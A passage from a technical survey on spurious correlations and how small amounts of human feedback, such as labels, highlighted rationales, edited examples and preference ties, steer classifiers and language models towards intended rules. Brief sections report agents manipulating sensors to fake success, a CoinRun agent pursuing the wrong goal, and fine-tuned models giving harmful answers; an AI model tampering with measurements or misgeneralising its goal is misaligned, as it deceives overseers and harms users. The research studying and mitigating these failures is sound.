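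Training could reduce the penalty to almost zero by pairing the sign of one feature with the fitted classifier, whose boundary cuts both rotated clouds in half. Nothing in the loss would favour the first feature over the second. If training used the second, the two heads would score 50% and 0%, so no number of labels could select a good one.

D-BAT, a related method, trains classifiers in sequence, each to disagree with the earlier ones on all the test inputs. This suits the rotated and reversed sets, where the mix rate is nearly 100%. On the faded set, where the two signs differ only half the time, it would favour an artificial second rule, such as weights (−4, 3), which treats a low first feature as evidence for the positive class.

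ACE, the method by Daniels and colleagues mentioned earlier in connection with the mix rate, requires only a lower bound on how often the rules disagree. With two heads, it works as follows:

1. Both heads fit the training labels.
2. For each test input in a batch, the algorithm calculates the probability that the first head predicts "negative" and the second "positive", and the probability of the reverse.
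3. It selects the inputs with the highest probability of each pattern. With a batch of 64 and a lower bound of 50%, split evenly between the patterns, it selects 16 inputs for each.
4. It treats the selected pattern as the correct answer for each head and updates the network, which makes the heads disagree more confidently on those inputs.
5. It repeats the selection for every batch, raising the lower bound gradually from zero.

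The algorithm lets the heads agree on the remaining inputs. Daniels and colleagues prove that the intended pair of rules reaches the lowest possible loss as long as the lower bound does not exceed the true mix rate for either pattern. Other pairs can reach the same loss, so a low loss does not prove that the heads have learned the intended rules.

#### What the comparisons found

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets with complete spurious correlations, varying the mix rate from 10% to 100%. They measured how well the two heads recovered the intended and the spurious rule. ACE with a lower bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. DivDis performed best at a rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as expected from their assumptions.

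The standard version of Waterbirds, which contains exceptions, gave these results:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% |

These figures depend on someone selecting the correct head, which the researchers did by using test labels to match heads to rules. They are also well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. The two experiments used different set-ups, but the gap suggests that a balanced labelled set is worth having where exceptions are available.

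Daniels and colleagues name two main limits. First, someone has to choose the lower bound. They propose trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, but they used test results to help set the cut-off. Second, heads can fit the training data and still learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as an unrelated feature of the images.

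ACE was also tested on detecting measurement tampering, where a model must tell real successes from cases in which an agent has manipulated the sensors. ACE came within 1% of the best method on one of two benchmarks. On the other, it beat the simple baselines but not the best method, which was trained on examples of sensors contradicting each other.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same approach can work for an agent that learns from rewards. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, an agent that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained agents on such levels and tested them on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

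| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent collected the coin only when it happened to be on the way. In one level, it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. ACE used unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels to build two candidate reward functions. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each and picked the one that showed the intended goal. This choice conveys one bit of information, and the difference between the last two rows suggests that it added about six percentage points. Part of the remaining gain may come from practice, because ACE trained on the new levels for another 100,000 steps and the ordinary agent did not. Fortune (2023) reported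 that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many levels.

Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also serve as a feature. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the useful split is between top and bottom. Images that mixed the left and right halves of digits would suggest a different split. The unlabelled images therefore narrow down the possible features before a person has to choose between them.

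### Which use suits which shift

For each use of a label, the table shows whether one correct label would be enough on three versions of the running example. In the last column, the second feature is near 12 or −12 at random.

| Use of the label | Rotated set | Swapped set | Second feature at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin retraining | Yes | No, the old labels contradict it | Yes, if the features conflict at that point |
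| Naming two groups | Yes | Yes | No, the groups follow the second feature |
| Choosing between the signs of the two features | Yes | No, both rules are wrong | Yes, if the features conflict at that point |

Naming groups works on the swapped set because it doesn't use the old labels. Choosing between rules relies on the old labels most, because the candidate rules must all fit them. Choosing between rules is the better option if a person has confirmed the old labels but the groups in the new data are unclear. Naming groups is safer if the groups are clear but the labelling rule may have changed.

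Retraining needs neither clear groups nor a list of candidate rules, but it usually needs more labels. Someone with only a few labels can use them both to name the groups and to choose a rule, then compare the two sets of predictions. If the predictions differ on many inputs, at least one of the methods' assumptions is wrong, and labelling more of those inputs would help to show which.

### Which points to label

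Labels are most useful for choosing between rules when they are for inputs on which the rules disagree. With a mix rate of 10%, a person labelling at random would need ten labels on average to reach the first such input. Lee and colleagues rank the inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are. In their test with digits and photographs, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head.

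Choosing which examples to label for retraining is harder when the new data contain several kinds of input. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) consider a stream of unlabelled images in which some are ordinary, some are noisy images of known classes and some show objects from no known class. The classifier should recognise the noisy images, and a separate detector should reject the unknown objects. A person can label only a small share of the stream.

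Their method ranks unlabelled images by their gradients. An image's gradient is the change in the network's weights that training on it would cause, using the network's own prediction as the label. The method subtracts the average gradient of the training data from each image's gradient, finds the direction in which these adjusted gradients vary most, and scores each image by the squared length of its adjusted gradient along that direction. A person then labels either the images with the highest scores, those with scores closest to a threshold that 95% of ordinary images fall below, or a mixture of the two.

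Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a default budget of 1,000 labels. Ordinary training scored 75.1% on noisy images. SCONE, which uses the unlabelled stream but no human labels, scored between 84.6% and 85.6% across three sources of unknown objects. The method with human labels scored between 88.3% and 90.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 94%.

Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, found that labelling the most unusual images wastes many of the available labels, because most of these images show objects from unknown classes. Their method ranks images by how unusual they are and looks for the point where known and unknown classes are equally common. Both kinds occur on either side of this point, so a single label cannot locate it. AHA therefore uses a noisy binary search, which narrows a range of plausible positions as labels come in. It then splits the remaining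 labels equally between the two sides.

The table compares three selection rules with a budget of 500 labels, using photographs of textures as the unknown objects.

| Selection rule | Ordinary images labelled | Corrupted images labelled | Unknown objects labelled | Accuracy on corrupted images | Unknown objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unusual images | 0 | 87 | 413 | 85.4% | 8.5% |
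| Images near the 95% threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 88.8% | 4.7% |

The selection rule changed accuracy by about three percentage points, and AHA roughly halved the share of unknown objects that the detector accepted. Across five sources of unknown objects, AHA averaged 90.0% on corrupted images and SCONE averaged 85.0%. On the three sources reported for both AHA and the gradient method, AHA scored within one point of the gradient method and used a few hundred labels instead of 1,000.

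Ranking inputs by the classifier's own uncertainty can still miss its most serious mistakes. Suppose new inputs for the running example were an even mixture of the rotated and reversed sets. The fitted classifier has low confidence on the rotated points, so their gradients are large. It is confidently wrong on the reversed points, and their gradients are almost zero because the method uses the classifier's prediction as the label. With a small labelling budget, almost all the inputs chosen from the top of the gradient ranking would be rotated points. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen inputs would reveal the errors on the reversed points, because every label there would differ from the classifier's prediction.

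## Marking the features that matter and editing examples

People can't label data from the new distribution until the shift happens, but someone who knows why a label is right can give the reason beforehand, using only the training data. They can mark the features that justify a label, or edit an example until a different label applies. In the running example, either kind of feedback can produce the weights (1, 0), which stay correct on all four moved test sets.

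### One statement about the features

Suppose a person says that only the first feature counts. The developer sets w₂ to zero and refits the classifier, so the score is w₁x₁ and the new weights are proportional to (1, 0). Every positive w₁ gives the same predictions, so the developer needs the training labels only to find the sign of w₁, and needs no test data.

If the person names the second feature by mistake, the same steps give (0, 1). This rule almost always predicts the class a point was drawn from, so it errs only on the rare points whose first feature has the unexpected sign for their class. A sample of 10,000 usually contains none of them. On such a sample, (0, 1) looks better than the right rule, because its boundary is 12 standard deviations from each class mean instead of 4 and, for weight vectors of length 1, its average logistic loss is nearly 3,000 times lower. A developer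 who tried both statements and kept the better fit would keep the wrong one, and only someone who understands the task can catch the mistake.

"Only the first feature counts" and "the second feature doesn't count" have the same effect when there are two features, but may not when there are three. Suppose the training data had a third feature with the same class means as the second, so that the usual fitting methods gave weights of (1, 3, 3). The first statement would reduce them to (1, 0, 0), but the second would leave (1, 0, 3), and the classifier would fail if the third feature reversed. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, acknowledge that marking irrelevant features has this limitation, since a model that stops using one shortcut can come to rely more heavily on another.

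### One edited example

Now suppose the person takes the positive point (4, 12) and changes it just enough to make it negative. They move the first feature from 4 to −4, leave the second alone, and label the result, (−4, 12), as negative. As before, let the class means stand for the training clouds. For a weight vector of length 1 and no offset, the margin is the smaller of

4w₁ + 12w₂ and 4w₁ − 12w₂,

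which equals 4w₁ − 12|w₂|. Any weight on the second feature, positive or negative, makes this smaller. The margin is widest at w₂ = 0, so the maximum-margin classifier has weights (1, 0).

Allowing an offset gives the same line. The negative examples are now (−4, −12) and (−4, 12), and the closest point to (4, 12) on the segment between them is (−4, 12). The boundary runs halfway between these two points, at x₁ = 0.

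The editor doesn't need to notice the second feature. It is 12 in both the original and the edited point, but their labels are opposite, so it cannot explain the difference. The edited point is also the centre of the reversed negative class. Ties can remove a spurious feature too, but an edit with its label also determines the sign of w₁.

A single edit is slightly less effective when the clouds have their full spread. With 10,000 training points, the maximum-margin weights are roughly (1, 0.16), which score about 98% on the reversed set. If the person edits every training point the same way, the second feature has the same distribution under both labels. Linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and least squares then all give (1, 0).

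Careless edits can undo the benefit. If the editor also lowers the second feature from 12 to 4, the new negative point is (−4, 4). With an offset allowed, the maximum-margin rule becomes x₁ + x₂ − 8, which misclassifies the reversed positive mean with a score of −16. Instructions to editors should therefore forbid changes that the new label doesn't require.

### Putting marks into training

Few real models have a single weight that a developer can set to zero to remove a misleading feature. In a photograph, that feature may be a patch of background that appears in different places, and a deep network combines thousands of pixels to produce a score. Developers therefore build the person's marks into the training procedure.

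#### Penalties on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the network's input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input feature changes slightly. A person supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ²,

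where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and θ stands for the network's weights. The second term grows when the output depends on a marked feature, and the third is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be.

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector, so marking the second feature adds a penalty of λw₂². With least squares, labels of plus and minus 1, and unlimited training data, this penalty changes the ratio of the second weight to the first from 3 to 3/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the ratio is 1.5, and the classifier scores 99.96% on the rotated set but close to 0% on the reversed set. Accuracy on the reversed set passes 50% only when λ exceeds 8, and it reaches 99.7% at λ = 29. A developer who tuned the penalty on rotated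 data could easily choose a value too small for the reversed set.

Ross and colleagues suggest raising the penalty weight λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large, rather than tuning it on held-out data from the training distribution, which contain the same misleading feature. In their tests, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network to guessing.

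One of those tests used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. The network scored 55% without marks. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised its score to 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. Another test used small coloured images that two different rules could classify. The network always learned the rule about the corner pixels, but marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other rule. This required marking about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

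Ross and colleagues also propose a method for when nobody can supply marks. It trains one network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another using those marks, and repeats. In the running example, the first model would be the fitted classifier. With the cut-off they often used, 0.67 of the largest gradient, only the second feature would be marked, so the next model would have weights (1, 0). A person would then only have to choose between the two rules.

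Marking a feature as irrelevant can also discard useful information. The paper describes a model of hospital readmissions in which asthma seemed to lower the risk for pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would remove this error but also prevent the model from learning that asthma raises the risk.

#### Contrast examples and joint prediction

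In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed a method for text in which annotators highlight rationales, the phrases that justify a document's label. The developer deletes some of these phrases to make contrast examples, then trains a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier that tolerates some violations of its training conditions. The method adds a condition to the usual ones, that deleting the phrases must move each document's score towards the wrong class by at least a set amount, μ.

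In the running example, deleting the first feature from (4, 12) leaves (0, 12). The score falls by 4w₁, so with μ = 1 the extra condition is 4w₁ ≥ 1. The usual condition is 4w₁ + 12w₂ ≥ 1. Setting w₁ = 1/4 satisfies both conditions even when w₂ = 0, so the shortest weight vector that meets both is (1/4, 0). With μ = 0.5, the second weight would be a third of the first.

More recently, Pruthi and colleagues train a language model to predict both the label and the highlighted words. The two tasks share the model's internal layers, so learning to find the evidence may also improve the features used for the label. In a two-feature linear classifier, the second task would have no effect, because there are no shared layers and it would not constrain the weights. Jain and colleagues use a stricter design, in which one model selects the evidence and a separate classifier receives only the selected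 words. If the selection is right, this is equivalent to setting w₂ to zero.

### Highlighted phrases in film reviews

*Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) tested all three text methods on film reviews in which annotators had highlighted phrases showing a positive or negative opinion. The table gives the accuracy of the linear support vector machine. The edited reviews in the second row are film reviews that people rewrote to reverse the opinion.

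| Test data | Labels only, 1,200 reviews | With rationales, 300 reviews | With rationales, 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 75.2% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| Edited reviews | 48.3% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 49.7% | 62.9% | 65.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 50.9% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Tweets | 49.8% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 55.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% |

The rationales made no statistically significant difference on the original collection. They did on all five others, where training on 300 reviews with rationales gave higher accuracy than training on 1,200 without. Adding reviews with only labels did not help, and accuracy on Yelp fell from 60.2% with 300 of them to 55.7% with 1,200.

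Part of the gain probably comes from a weak baseline. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) trained a linear support vector machine on about 1,700 other film reviews, without rationales, and it scored 79.9% on Yelp, higher than either figure in the last row of the table.

Accuracy also improved in two pretrained language models, BERT and ELECTRA. Predicting labels and rationales together raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp from 79.0% to 84.6%, and classifying only the selected words raised it to 94.7%. On tweets, classifying only the selected words did no better than training on labels alone. Vocabulary may explain the difference, since 78% of the words annotators highlighted also occurred in the Yelp reviews but only 31% in the tweets. Rationales for a quarter of the reviews were enough for joint prediction to raise BERT's accuracy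 on Amazon reviews from 78.1% to 85.3%.

#### Why rationales did not help with inference

Katakkar and colleagues repeated the language-model experiments on natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The rationales did not clearly help. On one set of sentences from other sources, ELECTRA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.5 without them and 81.9 with them.

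Their explanation is that words don't consistently indicate one label in this task. "Amazing" is positive in almost any film review, but a phrase such as "drinking water" can support agreement in one pair of sentences and contradiction in another. Annotators had highlighted only 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews but 80% in the inference data, so the inference highlights ruled out few words as irrelevant.

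The rationales may also have introduced a new shortcut. Highlighted words overlapped more between the two sentences when one followed from the other (0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they contradicted each other (0.09). Without the highlighting, the figures were closer, at 0.25 and 0.16. A model trained on rationales might therefore learn to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. However, Stacey and colleagues found gains on inference when they used rationales to guide a model's attention, so the failure may depend partly on the training method.

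### Rewriting reviews to change their label

Editing takes more effort than highlighting, but developers can use the edited examples as ordinary training data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or added sarcasm, and others changed a rating from three stars to eight. Each review took about five minutes to rewrite and cost 65 cents. The whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost $10,778.

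The original reviews contained misleading correlations. For example, a linear classifier treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive. An edited horror film review still contains "horror" but has the opposite label, so the word no longer predicts the opinion when the original and edited reviews are combined. The same applies to every genre, actor and irrelevant word that the editors left in place, just as the edit from (4, 12) to (−4, 12) left the second number unchanged.

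The edits also showed how much the original models depended on such words. A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other original reviews but 55.7% on edited ones. A network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews but 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. The edited reviews are useful because each is paired with an original, not because they represent real reviews better.

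#### A linear account of why edits work

Kaushik and colleagues (2020) explain this with a linear Gaussian model. A hidden cause z influences a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, and only x₁ influences the target y. Least squares puts no weight on x₂ if x₁ is measured exactly. But if the measurement is noisy, x₂ provides some of the missing information about x₁, because both depend on z. If the measurement noise has variance s and all effects and other variances equal 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 3/(3 + 2s) and s/(3 + 2s). They are equal at s = 3, and the weight on x₁ falls towards zero as the noise grows further.

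Text has no measurement noise as such, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the core features imperfectly, which has a similar effect. Editing breaks the link between x₂ and the target, so x₂ no longer helps predict it, even when x₁ is noisy.

They tested the account by replacing words with random ones before training. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing all the other words instead lowered its accuracy on film reviews by about 10 points but raised its accuracy on Yelp by 1.5 points. This pattern did not appear when the words were chosen automatically, from a network's attention or gradients, so the editors evidently found something that the automatic methods missed.

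Training on pairs of original and edited reviews also worked better than training on the same number of unedited reviews. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, four types of classifier all scored higher on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, by 1.7 to 10.2 percentage points. Training on reviews rewritten by programs produced smaller gains or none. However, the comparison matches the number of reviews, not their cost, and anyone who already has thousands of labelled reviews can add more for much less than 65 cents each.

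### Edits that cover only some core features

An edit teaches a classifier about the feature that changed. If the label depends on several core features and editors always change the same one, the others look as irrelevant to the classifier as the spurious features. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a caption about two children eating. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to compare verbs and may then miss the error when someone changes "two" to "three".

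They analyse this in a Gaussian model much like the running example, but with several core features. An edit moves a core feature by minus twice its class mean, as the edit from 4 to −4 does. If editors change all the core features, least squares recovers the rule that uses only those features, but otherwise the rule leaves out any core feature they didn't change.

Incomplete editing can be worse than none. Suppose all features have unit variance, and the mean vectors of the core and the spurious features both have length 1. Let a be the edited features' share of the core mean vector's squared length. On test data where the spurious features are pure noise, the average squared difference from the ideal scores is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits and 1/6 with no edits. These are equal at a = ½, so editing does harm when it covers less than half of the core signal. A direct calculation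 from Joshi and He's assumptions gives this threshold, although their proposition puts it at about 0.77.

Their experiments on natural language inference show the same problem. Each model in the table learned from 1,400 sentence pairs, and each column shows its results on one type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
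| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on examples with replaced or inserted words did best on their own type of edit and worse on the others than a baseline trained on unedited examples. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category of edit, transferred better. The pattern was weaker for a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

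Joshi and He also found that, for a fixed amount of training data, accuracy on sentences from other sources rose with the number of edit types. Asking several people to edit each example may add variety, since when two workers edited the same film review in the 2019 study, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. But crowd workers can also share habits, and in the inference data their edits strengthened two existing shortcuts, which linked shared words with agreement and negation with contradiction.

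In another experiment on inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs improved on training with the original examples alone, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited pairs did. The edited pairs could also make models less robust on difficult test examples. If writing a new pair takes as long as editing an old one, there is little reason to collect edits as training data for this task. According to the paper, edits can still be useful as test data, where experts can aim each one at a suspected weakness.

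### Marked regions in photographs

Research on images has concentrated on making marks more effective. A deep network can have a small gradient at a training image and a large one at a slightly different image, so a penalty applied only at the training images can leave the shortcut in place. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient found when the marked pixels vary within a set distance of the original image. Finding this maximum exactly is intractable, so they estimate it by sampling or searching, or calculate an upper bound. The change would not help a linear classifier, which has the same gradient everywhere.

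The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images. The last column shows the version that uses an upper bound.

| Dataset | No marks | Penalty by Ross and colleagues | Upper-bound penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a grey patch | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin lesions, some with coloured plasters | 51.7% | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves on varying backgrounds | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

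Marking the irrelevant region in 20% of the training images was enough to reduce the use of shortcuts considerably. Incorrect marks did more harm than missing ones. Marking too large an area was the most harmful error because it also suppressed core features, while marking slightly too small an area did little harm. An annotator who is unsure where the irrelevant region ends should therefore mark a smaller area.

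Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, are more sceptical of gradient penalties. In their experiments on small sets of images, the penalty by Ross and colleagues rarely did better than training on labels alone. They think this is partly because the gradients of the two loss terms can pull the weights in opposite directions. The two studies also use different data. Most of Tao and Shokri's comparisons involve few images and no deliberately added shortcut, so there is less for a penalty on irrelevant regions to remove.

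Their alternative asks annotators for a small region that is enough to justify the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar blue birds. Training alternates between two steps. The first fits the whole network to the labels. The second blanks out everything except the marked region and adjusts one added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region. Networks trained on 50 pictures of triangles pointing up or down were tested on which way pentagons pointed. Their accuracy averaged 83.3% with this method, 71.3% with labels alone and 59.6% with the gradient penalty.

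Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a marked box at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. They report that marks reduce the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten. Marking therefore saves money only when that factor is above four, but it can still be worthwhile below four when images are scarce, as they often are for rare diseases or faults in a new product.

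A person who can name the misleading feature may not need to mark regions. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) train one classifier to predict the label and another to predict the misleading feature, such as the background. They then penalise overlap between the image regions the two rely on. On a difficult set of dog photographs with changing backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 66.3%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On Waterbirds, the gain over Group DRO was only 1.5 points.

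This method needs training examples in which the label and the misleading feature disagree. They almost never disagree in the running example, so both classifiers would learn from the same labels. The penalty could make the classifiers differ, but nothing would determine which one used the first feature.

### Edits proposed by a program and judged by a person

Editing a photograph by hand is slow. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, leave the editing to an image generator and ask a teacher, who can be a person, only to judge the result:

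1. The generator changes an image until the classifier predicts a different class.
2. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier, and the cycle can start again.

At the point (4, 12), the smallest single-feature change that reverses the fitted classifier's prediction is lowering the second feature to just below −1⅓. A person would see that the changed point is still positive. Adding (4, −1.4) with a positive label makes (1, 0) the maximum-margin solution, so one such judgement can replace a manual edit.

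The generator must change as few features as possible for this to work. If it took the shortest path to the boundary, it would change both features together and cross at the origin. Just beyond that point the correct label is negative, so we would learn nothing from the person's answer. The choice of generator also mattered in the experiments. On a test set of grey squares against correlated backgrounds, the original accuracy, averaged over four groups of images, was 51.1%. Two of the four generators did not improve it, while the one that Bender and colleagues recommend raised it to 94.5%.

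The recommended version gave the best result on four of five datasets. On one of them, microscope images of ovarian follicles, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The method also worked when the training data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation. In most tests, however, the teacher was another model, trained on data without the correlation. A human was the teacher only in a test on the grey squares with a weaker correlation. The human's judgements helped, but the model's helped more. With random judgements, the classifier did no better than chance.

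### Blocking a direction inside a language model

Misleading features in a language model can be too abstract to highlight in a text. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, let people mark them inside the model instead. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers extract candidate directions automatically. A person or another model then inspects the text that activates each direction most strongly and selects the concepts that should play no part in the task. The researchers block these concepts during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts the model to the task.

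Blocking a direction u of length 1 means replacing the activations h with h − (u·h)u. In the running example, blocking (0, 1) turns the training point (4, 12) into (4, 0). The second weight then receives no gradient, so training from zero weights ends at (1, 0). Training from the fitted classifier would instead change only w₁ and leave w₂ at its old value. Blocking therefore stops a model from learning to use a feature, but does not directly remove its existing reliance on that feature.

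The main test concerned models that had learned to write insecure code and then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the selected concepts during fine-tuning reduced these answers about tenfold, without new training data and without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. As with highlighting words or marking pixels, the result depends on choosing the right concepts. Blocking (1, 0) instead of (0, 1) would produce the weights (0, 1), and the mistake would not show up in accuracy on the training task.

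## Comparisons and ties in preference training

Someone has to recognise a misleading concept before they can block it. For most of the feedback that shapes language models, a person only has to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one or report a tie. Picking winners can leave a spurious feature in place, but ties can weaken it even if nobody has noticed it.

### From comparisons to logistic regression

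In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance that the person picks A. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

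Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting language model, called the reference, and scores a response y as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to y. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

If the scores are linear in fixed features, reward modelling and DPO both reduce to logistic regression on feature differences. The loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−βw·Δφ)), where Δφ is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, w is the weights (for DPO, their change from the reference model), and β = 1 for a reward model.

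The running example therefore carries over to comparisons. Suppose the differences cluster around (4, 12). Listing each pair in the opposite order gives a second cluster around (−4, −12), and the fitted weights are again proportional to (1, 3). If the differences later cluster around (4, −12), the model scores the worse response higher almost every time. Only the offset set has no counterpart, because adding 24 to the second feature of both responses leaves their difference unchanged.

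### Where the spurious weight comes from

Real comparisons are much noisier than the running example, and preference training often changes a language model only slightly. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues analyse this case by assuming that βw·Δφ is nearly always much smaller than 1. Each pair pulls the weights along Δφ with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(βw·Δφ), which is then close to ½ − βw·Δφ/4. With unlimited data, the pulls balance when

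Σw = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of entries of Δφ. For one core and one spurious feature, the off-diagonal entry of Σ is the average product of the core and spurious differences.

Suppose the preferred response averages 0.2 higher on each feature, the two differences vary independently with variance 1, and β = 1. The diagonal entries of Σ are 1 + 0.2² = 1.04 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The two weights are equal by symmetry, so 1.08w = 0.4 and w = 0.37. (Without the approximation, both weights would be 0.40.) The model agrees with the recorded choice in 61% of training pairs. If the average difference in the spurious feature changes to −0.2, the two features' average contributions to the score cancel and accuracy falls to 50%.

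Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight. One is mean bias, where preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The other is correlation leakage, where the spurious difference rises and falls with the core difference, so weight moves from the core feature to the spurious one. The table shows how they interact, with variances of 1 and β = 1 as before.

| Average differences (core, spurious) | Covariance | Core weight | Spurious weight |
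|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |

In the first row, preferred responses have more of the spurious feature than their core feature predicts, and the weight is positive. In the second row, they have less, so the weight is negative even though the average spurious difference is zero. In the third row, they have exactly the predicted amount, and the two sources cancel.

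More comparisons from the same distribution only make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after a shift into two parts. The first comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, apart from a small effect of regularisation. The second comes from the weights that unlimited data would produce, so more pairs from the same distribution don't reduce it.

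This seems to conflict with Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), who note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that unlimited data can separate two features as long as they are not perfectly correlated. The third row of the table shows how both can be right. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the core features, and the trained model can represent those features exactly, the two sources cancel and the weight on the spurious feature goes to zero. But if the trained model has only a noisy version of the core features, or if the spurious feature slightly sways judges, that feature still helps to predict their choices and keeps its weight however many pairs people compare.

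### Why training on ties works

To train on a tie, a developer adds the pair to the data as an ordinary comparison and picks the winner by tossing a coin. The loss function stays the same. The random winners cancel each other out only if the model already scores the two responses equally.

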